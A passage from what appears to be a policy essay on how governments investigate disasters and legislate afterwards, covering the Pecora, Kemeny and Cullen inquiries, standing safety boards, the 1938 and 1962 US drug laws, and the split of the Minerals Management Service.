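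In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former prosecutor, to write its final report. He thought the evidence was too thin and persuaded the senators to reopen the inquiry. The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025) describes how he walked into banks with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents, and waited while employees collected the papers. His staff copied records through the night. He scheduled a hearing only after he had found something incriminating.

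Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, testified in February 1933, as bank runs were spreading across the country. He admitted that he had earned over $1.2 million in 1929 and had sold shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. The bank had also raised $50 million from investors and, without telling them, put it into the Cuban sugar industry, where its loans had gone bad. Mitchell resigned soon afterwards.

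The hearings influenced legislation long before the committee reported. Senator Glass and Representative Steagall had already proposed a banking bill, and they tightened it in response to Pecora's findings, according to *Securities Regulation*, an encyclopedia article. Their 1933 act separated commercial banks from firms that sold securities. Congress also required companies to disclose information to investors, and in June 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission. The committee's report came out ten days after Roosevelt signed the law creating the commission. It made no concrete legislative proposals, partly because Congress had already acted, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*.

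Pecora gave the public villains, which helped to pass laws but was a poor way to establish what had caused the Depression. The economist Eugene White found in 1986 that banks with securities businesses had failed less often than other banks in the early 1930s. The abuses were real, and disclosure was a sensible response to them. But when Congress separated commercial banking from the securities business, it probably didn't address the main reason banks had failed.

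Committees also compete over hearings, because any committee with a claim to the subject can hold them. In 2009 at least five congressional committees and panels were investigating the financial crisis at once, and Roll Call's *Create a 9/11 Commission for Financial Reform* (2009) warned that they might reach different conclusions and produce piecemeal reform.

### The Kemeny Commission

President Carter gave his commission on the Three Mile Island accident six months to do its work. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and its twelve members included a state governor and a woman who lived near the plant. Congress gave it subpoena power, and its staff took more than 150 formal statements from witnesses.

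The commission reported at the end of October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. It also faulted the operators' training, which had not prepared them for a small leak; the control room, which had set off more than 100 alarms within minutes; and the plant's manufacturer, which had failed to act on its own engineers' warnings about the earlier incident.

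The commission was just as critical of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed the plant. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and on issuing licences, and had no systematic way to learn from smaller failures at working reactors. The commission concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, and proposed replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator who answered to the president.

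Carter accepted most of the report but rejected that proposal. He kept the five-commissioner structure, appointed a new chairman, and in 1980 gave the chairman more control over the staff and over emergencies. Meanwhile, the nuclear industry created its own body to raise standards, as the report had recommended.

Kemeny's commission had all the advantages that the political scientist Jordan Tama later thought important. His *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2012) hypothesises that commissions influence policy more if they respond to a crisis, the executive appoints them and their task is narrow. His book *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), which uses a database of commissions and more than 200 interviews, argues that they help most in a crisis, when policymakers feel they must act but can't agree on what to do. Even so, Carter did not adopt the commission's main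 remedy, though he accepted its diagnosis.

### The Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and 167 people died. The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. He sat with three technical advisers and could compel witnesses to attend. Troy Media notes that he heard evidence for 180 days and reported in November 1990.

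Much of the platform lay on the seabed, so Cullen had to reconstruct the accident largely from testimony. He concluded that the day shift had probably removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that wasn't leak-tight. The platform used written permits to tell crews which equipment was out of service, but the night shift didn't learn that the valve was missing, so they started the pump when another one failed. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil towards Piper Alpha after the first explosion, which fed the fire.

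Cullen then asked why nobody had noticed that the permit system was failing. The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha the month before, and he judged its inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety. The department was also responsible for promoting oil production. A longer list of detailed rules would not have helped much, because inspectors could have checked every one and still missed how the crew actually worked.

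He therefore recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator. He also wanted each operator to write a "safety case" that identifies what could cause a major accident and argues that the operator has reduced those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator has to accept the safety case before the platform may operate. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, moved responsibility for offshore safety in 1991 and made safety cases compulsory through regulations in 1992.

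Neither idea was new. Britain had required similar documents from large chemical plants on land since 1984. In 1980, trade union members of a government committee had argued against leaving offshore safety with the Department of Energy, but the majority overruled them. Cullen's inquiry gave existing proposals an authority they had lacked.

### How a standing board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for a standing investigator. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration. Pielke's *The Case for a US Disaster Review Board* explains that Congress made the board independent seven years later because it had to investigate other parts of its own department.

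After a crash, the board's staff lead the investigation and invite organisations with relevant knowledge to take part. These "parties" usually include the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the FAA. They lend engineers and pilots, see the facts as investigators collect them, and may propose conclusions. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The board's own staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause.

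The board leaves liability to the courts, and federal law bars anyone from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so witnesses and companies have less to fear from cooperating. The board also can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, though the FAA has to reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. This limit has an advantage, because a board that wrote safety rules would eventually have to investigate whether its own rules had caused a crash.

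A drawback of the party system is that the board depends on the companies that know most about an accident, which also have the most to lose. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that the board also relied on the FAA or others for roughly one in five fatal crashes.

### Two American boards under pressure

People had proposed an NTSB for computer security since 1991, according to a workshop report from Harvard's Belfer Center. President Biden ordered one, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2021 after hackers entered government networks through SolarWinds software, and it began work in 2022. Trey Herr, an expert on cyber policy, told a Senate committee that private companies couldn't do the job because security firms have to think of their clients and hacked companies have to think of their reputations (Herr, 2024).

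The new board resembled the NTSB only loosely. Its members were officials and private experts who served part-time, it sat inside the Department of Homeland Security, and it had no subpoena power. It never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, because the department gave it a different first assignment. Even so, in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate.

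The Atlantic Council (2024) advised Congress to put the board into law, partly to protect it from political pressure, but Congress didn't. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed every member with a short memo about "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The board was still studying Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, at the time (Corporate Compliance Insights, *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked*). Senators asked for the board's return (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*), but it does not appear to have resumed work by October 2026.

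The Chemical Safety Board has lasted much longer because Congress created it by law, in 1990. It has just over 40 employees, who investigate major industrial accidents, and it can't fine anyone, though companies tend to follow its advice, according to TribLive. A president can't close it alone, so Trump has repeatedly asked Congress to stop funding it. Congress instead gave it $14 million for the year to 30 September 2026, by votes of 397–28 and 82–15, as Safety+Health reports in *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The main chemical industry association lobbied to keep the board. In May 2026, Trump was seeking to end its funding for the sixth time while it investigated a disaster at a mill in Longview, Washington, OPB (2026) reported.

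A statute protects a board's existence better than it protects its members' jobs. NRDC's *To Avoid the Next Disaster, "This Mistake Must Not Reoccur"* says one advantage of the NTSB is that a president can remove its members only for cause. Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair in May 2025 anyway, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such protections doubtful.

### Powers, staff and timing

| Investigator | Created by | Could compel evidence | Expertise | Time to report |
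|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pecora hearings | Senate resolution | Yes | A small committee staff | 27 months |
| Kemeny Commission | President's order | Yes, after Congress agreed | Temporary specialists | Under 7 months |
| Cullen inquiry | Minister, under existing law | Yes | A judge and three technical advisers | 28 months |
| NTSB | Statute | Yes | Permanent investigators and lent specialists | Usually one to two years |
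| Cyber Safety Review Board | President's order | No | Part-time officials and private experts | 5 to 8 months |
| Chemical Safety Board | Statute | Yes | A small permanent staff | Often more than a year |

Subpoena power matters most when the company under investigation holds nearly all the evidence. Pecora's predecessors asked banks for records and got almost nothing. In 2010 the House of Representatives voted to give the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon subpoena power, but the Senate never passed the bill. Even investigators with clear subpoena power can face long delays. Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, resisted the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas until an appeals court ruled against it in 2014.

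A subpoena also can't produce records that nobody kept. When the NTSB investigated the MAX 9 panel, Boeing could not find any record of its employees removing it. Someone investigating an AI system would face the same problem if the developer had not stored the system's logs. Legislators need to require developers to keep those logs before an accident happens.

Technical staff have to understand the industry without depending on it. NTSB members can't work for transport companies or own any part of one, as the economist Simon Johnson points out in *A Plan To Keep Wall Street From Blowing Everything Up Again*. The Cyber Safety Review Board instead appointed people who still worked in the technology industry. That gave it current knowledge, but some members had to judge their employers' competitors.

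Investigators who take too long miss the chance to influence the law. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis missed its statutory deadline as its members fell out, and the Hoover Institution described it as "essentially disintegrating". It reported in January 2011, six months after Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The CFA Institute called this a missed opportunity. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq War took seven years and produced 2.6 million words. But a rushed report can convince people of the wrong cause. The NTSB avoids much of this conflict between speed and accuracy by publishing preliminary facts within about a month and the probable cause later, and it can issue urgent recommendations in between.

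Outsiders can also check the reasoning in a published report, and officials will find it harder to ignore. Some evidence has to stay secret, such as a method of attack that still works, but an investigator can withhold it and still publish findings on who knew of the danger and what they did.

### The case for permanent investigators

*Policy Shock* argues that governments should create standing expert agencies to identify the causes of crises and make recommendations. A permanent team already has its powers, laboratories and working relationships on the day of an accident, and it can check years later whether anyone followed its advice. It also doesn't need a minister's permission to begin, which matters when the government may be at fault. To address the same problem, the Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) proposes criteria for holding an inquiry when ministers have failed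 to call one.

The argument rests on a few agencies. A Duke University team behind the book compared the NTSB with the Chemical Safety Board and interviewed officials at both (Bass Connections, *Regulatory Disaster Scene Investigation (2014-2015)*). Officials know their own agency well but aren't neutral judges of its value. The comparison also showed that a permanent board can fail. In 2014, a congressional investigation blamed the Chemical Safety Board's chairman for driving away its experienced investigators. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, concluded that independence is necessary but not enough, and that leadership and good relationships with industry and regulators also matter.

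Aviation may also be unusually easy to learn from. Aircraft of the same model fly thousands of times a day, so investigators see many related failures and can test whether a change worked. A board for banking crises might wait decades between major cases. The Netherlands has dealt with these long gaps by giving one safety board responsibility for many sectors, as the Institute for Government's *The Dutch Safety Board* explains. The law professors Awrey and Judge (2024) suggest a new congressional commission on American finance every ten years.

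One-off inquiries may work better than their critics assume. *Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises*, a comparison of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, concludes that such inquiries consistently lead to useful reforms. Inquiries also start with public attention, which permanent bodies usually lack. In January 2001 an expert commission warned that terrorists would probably attack Americans on American soil within 25 years. Tama recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) that the press barely covered the report and the new administration largely ignored it until the September 11 attacks.

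## Getting a law passed while attention lasts

Many laws passed after disasters were proposed before them. In January 2001, a commission warned of terrorist attacks and proposed a national agency for homeland security. Congress did little with the idea until after September 11, then created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

### How a proposal meets a problem

Kingdon based his account of policy windows on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He found that a particular person often brought the three streams together, and called such people policy entrepreneurs. A policy entrepreneur might be a senator, a civil servant or a campaigner who spends years on a proposal and waits for a chance to present it as the solution to a problem.

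This helps explain why a law can fit the preceding crisis badly. Advocates attach a proposal to whatever problem has the public's attention, even if they wrote it for a different one. It also explains why half-finished ideas tend to fail. Brookings describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly developed, technically sound and easy to implement, and few people can write such a proposal during a few weeks of public anger.

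According to Kingdon, a window may close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, or because they fail to get a result and stop trying. It may also close because the event drops out of the news, the people in office change, or nobody has a workable proposal. A weakness of the model is that people generally recognise a window only after a law has passed. If Congress passes nothing, a defender of the model can always conclude that one of the streams was missing.

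In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied who mobilises after natural disasters and industrial accidents. He found that most such focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in a field. Organised groups then compete over the event. Some try to draw in a wider public, while others try to contain the issue, for instance by presenting an accident as one company's mistake.

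The results therefore depend on who was already active in the field. Birkland's *After Disaster* contrasts earthquakes, where scientists and engineers had long lobbied for government programmes, with hurricanes, where no comparable group was pressing for change. According to a summary of the book by the distributor Woodslane, the Exxon Valdez spill ended a 14-year deadlock over oil-spill law because the damage was so visible. Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

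### A test in 85 countries

Birkland's cases show how a disaster can change policy, but not how often one does. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues looked for a general effect in 85 countries. They used governments' progress reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international plan for reducing disaster risk agreed in 2005. In each two-year reporting cycle, governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities in areas such as early warning and public education. The study measured policy change by how much each country's average score rose or fell from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015.

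They compared these changes with the floods, storms, earthquakes, epidemics and other natural hazards of 2007–2011, using an international database of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. A storm that shocks one country may be ordinary in another, so they divided each figure by that country's long-term average. They repeated the analysis with averages over 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and checked whether national income, starting scores or the type of hazard altered the result.

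The correlation between policy change and the number and severity of disasters was close to zero and slightly negative. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those that had suffered unusually bad years did not report more than the others. Japan and Chile both had economic losses several times their long-term averages, but Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase, while Japan's did not change.

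Japan's score also shows a limit of the measure, because Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in those same years. The scores cover general disaster policy, and governments rated themselves. The study also judged severity by each country's own standards. Australia's death toll was almost three times its long-term average because floods and storms had killed 21 people, which few would call a national crisis. The study is good evidence against the simple idea that more disaster brings more reform, but weaker evidence about how governments respond to a rare event that shocks a whole country.

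A law should be easier to pass after an industrial accident than after a natural hazard in one respect, and harder in another. An oil spill, unlike a flood, involves a company that reporters can name and legislators can summon. But a law about drilling imposes costs on firms that can pay lobbyists to fight it, while a law about floods mostly commits the government to plan and spend. Nohrstedt and colleagues had no data on which effect is larger. Their more general point probably does apply to industry: the size of the harm alone is a poor guide to whether policy will change, so an explanation has to include what politicians and organised groups do afterwards.

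### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the 1938 act

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is a standard American example of a law that followed a deadly disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a study of the act's origins, calls it commonplace among scholars to claim that new regulatory statutes follow tragedies and scandals. In the usual account, a shocking event provokes a public outcry, which pushes politicians to regulate. The 1938 act fits this account only in part, because the bill was more than four years old when the disaster occurred and most of the public seems never to have heard of the bill.

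The existing law dated from 1906. Its main champion, the chemist Harvey Wiley, expected government chemists to find bad products and explain the violations to the makers, who would then comply (Junod, 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*). Under it, the FDA could seize a medicine with a false label, but it couldn't stop a company from selling a poisonous one that was truthfully labelled.

In the spring of 1933 officials and outside lawyers drafted a replacement, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it on 12 June. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, described in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* how the affected industries resisted for the next five years. They had members in every congressional district, and newspapers, afraid of losing advertising, sided with them. But the companies expected some law to pass and worried that they would lose their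 customers' trust if they defeated the bill outright, so they mostly tried to weaken it.

In 1935 the Senate voted 44–29 to limit the FDA's power to seize misbranded products in many places at once. The House passed its own version in 1936, but the bill died because the chambers couldn't agree whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police drug advertising. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

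That autumn the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The company's pharmacist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and had checked only the mixture's appearance, flavour and smell. The first shipments left in early September, and on 11 October the American Medical Association received reports from doctors in Tulsa that patients had died, as the FDA later recounted. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the toll as 71 adults and 34 children.

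The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the medicine only because of its name. An "elixir" has to contain alcohol, and this one didn't, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

The bill before Congress would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, but still only after the company had begun selling it. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed the 1933 draft. Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill on new drugs, and a House committee added a fuller version to the main bill.

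Under the final text, a company had to apply before selling a new drug and submit the drug's safety tests, composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label, along with samples. Officials could refuse if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe, and the company could appeal to a court. If officials did nothing for 60 days, a period they could extend to 180, the company could start selling. Cavers believed Congress would never have accepted a general licensing system for these industries, but after the deaths, Copeland's bill for a limited one passed the Senate without debate.

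The deaths did much less to advance the rest of the reform. By March 1938 Congress had left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as makers of branded remedies wanted. Apple growers, who feared tighter limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a House committee to let any one of more than 80 federal district courts block the new rules nationwide. The agriculture secretary said he would rather keep the old law than accept that clause. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause, and Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938.

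Accounts of the act differ on how much the outcry mattered. FDA's *Part II*, an official history, credits the outcry with pushing the whole bill through Congress. ACSH, an advocacy group, describes letters to Roosevelt from the mothers of children who had died, and women's organisations that rallied behind the bill. Cavers points out that those organisations had worked for the bill since 1933. He also found that the *New York Times* had mentioned it on the front page only once in five years, and that consumer groups were still asking about the bill's progress five months after it became law.

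Cavers's dates are hard to dispute, although he admitted that he was biased and may have wanted to credit the bill's long-standing supporters. Congress would probably have passed some law without the deaths, though perhaps later. The new-drug clause is the only part of the law that clearly resulted from them.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A disaster in 1937 led to a new safety clause in a bill that was already about safety, whereas the bill rescued by a disaster in 1962 had a sponsor who cared mainly about prices. That sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, had begun hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. He thought companies charged too much for new medicines that were often no better than old ones. His bill of April 1961 would have made them license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. It would also have made them prove that a new drug worked, partly to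 stop them charging high prices for useless changes.

By June 1962, Senate staff, officials from President Kennedy's administration and industry lawyers had met without Kefauver's knowledge and agreed on a much weaker version of his bill. On 15 July the *Washington Post* published a story that Kefauver's staff had passed to its reporter. It said that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

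Kennedy then asked for a stronger bill, the Senate passed one by 78–0 on 23 August, and he signed it on 10 October. The law left out the compulsory licences but kept the requirement to prove efficacy, which companies now had to support with "adequate and well-controlled" studies. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, whereas previously they could go ahead if the FDA did not object. *The Real Thalidomide Baby* (Glauberman, 1997) describes Congress as reacting quickly to the tragedy. Congress did move quickly in the final weeks, but it could do so because Kefauver had already spent more than two years on hearings and a bill.

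Requiring proof of efficacy was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that the FDA did not discover the link with birth defects. The agency learned of it from Germany and Australia when everyone else did, and the company then withdrew its application. Kelsey had held the drug back under the 1938 act, mainly because she doubted the safety data and had read reports of nerve damage.

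That doesn't mean the old law was good enough. Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete to stop the 60-day review period from running out. Meanwhile, the company had given some 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experiment, which it could do because almost nobody supervised drug trials. The Cato Institute itself acknowledges this in another paper, which also quotes an FDA commissioner who explained that the agency had always considered whether a drug worked, because a strict definition of safety would have required it to ban insulin. The 1962 law made that practice a formal requirement and tightened the rules for trials. People still argue about its effect on the number of new drugs.

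### Two crises without a comparable law

On 7 September 2017 Equifax, a company that compiles credit histories, disclosed that hackers had taken personal data on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. Equifax had failed to repair a known software flaw, though a fix had been available for months. Several congressional committees summoned its former chief executive. Members had introduced data security bills for more than a decade, so Congress already had proposals to work from.

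Congress passed no general data-security law after the Equifax breach. Many Republicans and companies wanted a single federal standard that would displace state laws, while many Democrats refused to give up stronger state protections. The public also had trouble seeing the harm, because nobody could point to particular people whom the breach had ruined, and in 2020 American prosecutors attributed it to members of the Chinese military rather than to thieves who sold the data. Congress did make credit freezes free in May 2018, but as part of an act whose main purpose was to loosen banking rules.

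Congress even weakened one protection after the breach. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had written a rule barring financial companies from using contract clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. Equifax had briefly put such a clause in the terms of the credit monitoring it offered to victims. On 24 October 2017, 47 days after Equifax disclosed the breach, the Senate voted 51–50 to cancel the rule, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

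The East Palestine derailment was easier to understand. On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train came off the rails in the small Ohio town. Three days later officials let crews burn vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, from five of its tank cars, and a black cloud rose over the area. No one died, but television showed frightened residents and dead fish. The NTSB reported within three weeks that a wheel bearing had overheated.

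Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J.D. Vance, introduced a railway safety bill on 1 March. It would have required two-person crews and set rules for trackside heat detectors. A Senate committee approved it 16–11 in May, but the full Senate never voted on it. Railway companies lobbied against parts of it, and House Republican leaders wanted to wait for the NTSB's final findings, which came in June 2024. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill, and both sponsors left the Senate that month.

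The derailment still led to some changes without a new federal statute. Ohio passed its own crew and detector rules eight weeks later, and in April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required two-person crews on most trains under powers it already had.

### How long the responses took

The table's three columns of figures give the number of days from the start of each crisis to a later event. The first is an early order from a national authority that bound companies or the public. The second is the head of state signing or promulgating a law. The third is a new body opening or taking over its duties, which doesn't measure how well the body worked.

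| Crisis and starting date | Early national order | Main law | Regulator at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 11 October 1937 | Within about 10: seizures of the drug | 257 | Existing FDA |
| Thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | None before the law | 87 | Existing FDA |
| Exxon Valdez, 24 March 1989 | 0: closure of the port | 512 | Existing Coast Guard |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 0: grounding of civil flights | 69 | 159: new agency took over airport screening |
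| Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 2: limits on short selling | 674 | 1,039: Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | 16: freeze on new drilling permits | No general drilling-safety law | 529: new safety bureau, created by order |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | 0: evacuation | 474 | 558: Nuclear Regulation Authority |
| Equifax, 7 September 2017 | 683: settlement with federal regulators | None in that Congress | None |
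| Boeing 737 MAX, 10 March 2019 | 3: grounding | 658 | Existing FAA |
| East Palestine, 3 February 2023 | 18: clean-up order | None in that Congress | None |

Orders came within three weeks in eight of the ten cases. The timing of laws varied far more. The seven in the table took between 69 and 674 days, with a median of 474, and the slower ones still needed support long after the first wave of news coverage. After Deepwater Horizon, the House passed a drilling bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it.

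These figures depend heavily on where the count begins. Thalidomide's German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961, and counting from then gives more than 300 days instead of 87. Counting from the crisis also leaves out most of the work on the two drug laws. Roosevelt signed the 1938 act 1,839 days after Copeland introduced the first bill, and the 1962 amendments became law about 18 months after Kefauver introduced his. The figures also depend on which law is treated as the main one. Congress passed a bank rescue 18 days after Lehman failed, but that act funded an emergency response and did not reform regulation.

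### Which conditions the cases favour

Having a bill already drafted clearly helped in 1938, 1962 and 1990. But Congress wrote most of its aviation security law after the September 2001 attacks and still passed it in 69 days. A decade of draft bills did nothing for the people whose data Equifax had lost. Having a draft ready seems to shorten the process once legislators want to act, but it does much less to make them want to act.

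The cause also needs to be clear enough to suggest a remedy. One untested ingredient killed the elixir's victims, so testing was the obvious answer. People still dispute how COVID-19 began. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), AI Impacts' list of events that raised concern about a technology, found no significant policy change from the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory. President Trump did restrict funding for some dangerous virus research in 2025, but through an executive order rather than a law. The public can also blame the wrong technology. AI Impacts includes mad cow disease among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops, although the crops had nothing to do with the disease.

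Identifiable victims may partly explain why the deaths of children in 1937 led to a new law, while the Equifax breach, which exposed the data of 147 million people, did not lead to a comparable one. They can't explain everything, because the East Palestine derailment had victims who could be interviewed on television, and the rail safety bill that followed still stalled.

Weak or divided opposition is hard to test as an explanation for why bills pass, because observers usually judge the opposition's strength after they know who won. The explanation does seem to fit the drug and rail cases. In the 1930s the drug companies were afraid to be seen killing the bill, and by August 1962 no senator would vote against a drug bill. After the East Palestine derailment, the railways could object to particular rules without appearing to defend the accident. But if Brown and Vance had succeeded, historians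 would probably say that the derailment had weakened the railways.

Party control matters most when the parties disagree about regulation itself. Congress passed no securities law for more than three years after the crash of 1929, then passed one less than three months after Roosevelt took office with large Democratic majorities. Dodd-Frank passed with very few Republican votes. But a Republican president signed the Oil Pollution Act when Democrats controlled Congress, and in 2010 a Democratic Congress passed no drilling-safety law under a Democratic president.

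Nobody can rank the five conditions from these cases. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only ten crises. The conditions also overlap, since a visible victim makes it harder for an industry to resist. Most of the cases are famous, so adding less successful attempts to legislate, such as the one after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, could change the pattern. A fair test would also define each condition in advance and have people judge whether it was present without knowing whether a law passed.

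The drafted bill deserves the most attention from someone who has to prepare, because it's the one condition that officials can arrange beforehand. Cavers came to regret how his own group had handled its bill. They had rushed to introduce it before the session ended in June 1933, and had met the industries without showing them a text. He later thought they should have circulated the finished draft to companies and consumer groups first, because they could then have started with some of the changes that opponents later forced on them, with less suspicion on both sides.

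## Deciding what to do with the regulator that failed

Lawmakers drafting a law after a crisis have to decide which body will carry it out, and the obvious candidate is often the regulator that people blame. The government can strengthen that regulator, split it, move it to another part of government, or abolish it and create a new one. Each choice depends on a view of what went wrong, though ministers rarely state that view.

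| Choice | Diagnosis it assumes | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen it | It had too little power, money or expertise | An agency that didn't use its old powers gets new ones |
| Split it | Its duties conflicted, and safety lost | Two agencies have to coordinate work that one used to do, under the same political pressure |
| Move it | Its parent ministry wanted the industry to grow | The pressure came from higher up and continues |
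| Abolish and replace it | The industry had captured it, so that it served the companies it oversaw | The new body hires the same people, or loses those who understood the industry |

If the problem was poor leadership, none of these is needed, because a government can replace an agency's head without changing the agency. Governments often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which diagnosis was right.

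### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased tracts of seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling, and collected royalties, the government's share of the value of what they extracted. On 19 May 2010, 29 days after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered his department to divide the agency. He called its three missions "distinct and conflicting" in the department's announcement, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). MMS collected about $13 billion a year, and strict safety rules could slow the drilling that produced the money.

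Critics also believed the industry had captured the agency. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with company staff (AP, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026). Danielle Brian, the head of a watchdog group, told Congress that MMS largely saw itself as a partner of industry (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*).

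Salazar's order set up three successors. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management plans and sells leases, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspects rigs and enforces the rules, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collects the money. The revenue office began work in October 2010. Leasing and safety were so closely connected that officials needed another year to separate them.

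The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission, thought this reform did not go far enough. In January 2011 it traced the immediate causes of the spill to mistakes by BP and two contractors, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure. Its co-chairmen complained that safety officials would still report to the same senior official as leasing officials. They wanted a "walled off" safety agency whose head served a term of five or six years, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

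### Carrigan's evidence

The regulation scholar Christopher Carrigan doubts that the combined structure was the main reason MMS failed. In *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of *Policy Shock*, he shows that the agency's revenue and drilling staff already worked apart. A previous secretary had combined the three jobs in 1982 because the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in unpaid royalties. The secretary put royalty collection in a separate division in Colorado so that it would get proper attention, while the engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf of Mexico. The two groups shared so little information that the agency struggled to check what companies owed. The 2008 scandal involved a small revenue programme in Colorado whose staff had no part in approving wells. But a separate report, published six days after Salazar's order, found that inspectors in Louisiana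 had accepted meals and sports tickets from companies.

Before the spill, hardly anyone in Congress thought the agency had too many jobs. Several bills in 2008 and 2009 would have reorganised it, but none would have broken it up, and one would have merged it with the office that managed drilling on land. Congress mainly complained that the agency was failing to collect money. From 1986 to 2009, Congress's audit office published 34 reports on the agency's revenue work and seven on its management of offshore energy.

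Carrigan's alternative explanation is political pressure to drill. He counted 22 congressional hearings between 1982 and 1995 at which the agency's staff testified and which dealt substantially with regulation. In the next 14 years there was only one, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Meanwhile, Congress waived royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, and two presidents opened more of the seabed to exploration. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

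Carrigan still puts some of the blame on the structure. In his book *Structured to Fail* (2017), he compared many federal agencies and found that regulators with other duties tend to perform worse against their goals. At MMS, leasing and safety staff worked side by side, so pressure to lease more seabed could easily reach the people responsible for safety, according to a review by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The commission had similarly written that the combination left the agency "more susceptible to outside pressures". He and the commission differ mainly over whether a split would help. A split probably helps only if the new safety agency can resist the politicians who were applying the pressure, and Salazar left both bureaus under the same assistant secretary.

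The hearings are weaker evidence than they look, since Congress may have ignored drilling safety because there had been no large spill to investigate. But events after the split support Carrigan. The two bureaus kept sharing a New Orleans office and a computer system. A task force listed 49 points at which they depended on each other, and one official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a problem.

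Carrigan concludes that the split was largely symbolic, and that this was useful because it left the government free to follow public opinion. By March 2011 the public again ranked economic growth above environmental protection, and by a wider margin than before the spill. Carrigan's argument here is less convincing, because people who lose interest in a risk haven't necessarily decided to accept it, and their views before the spill rested partly on assurances like Obama's.

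### The merger of 2026

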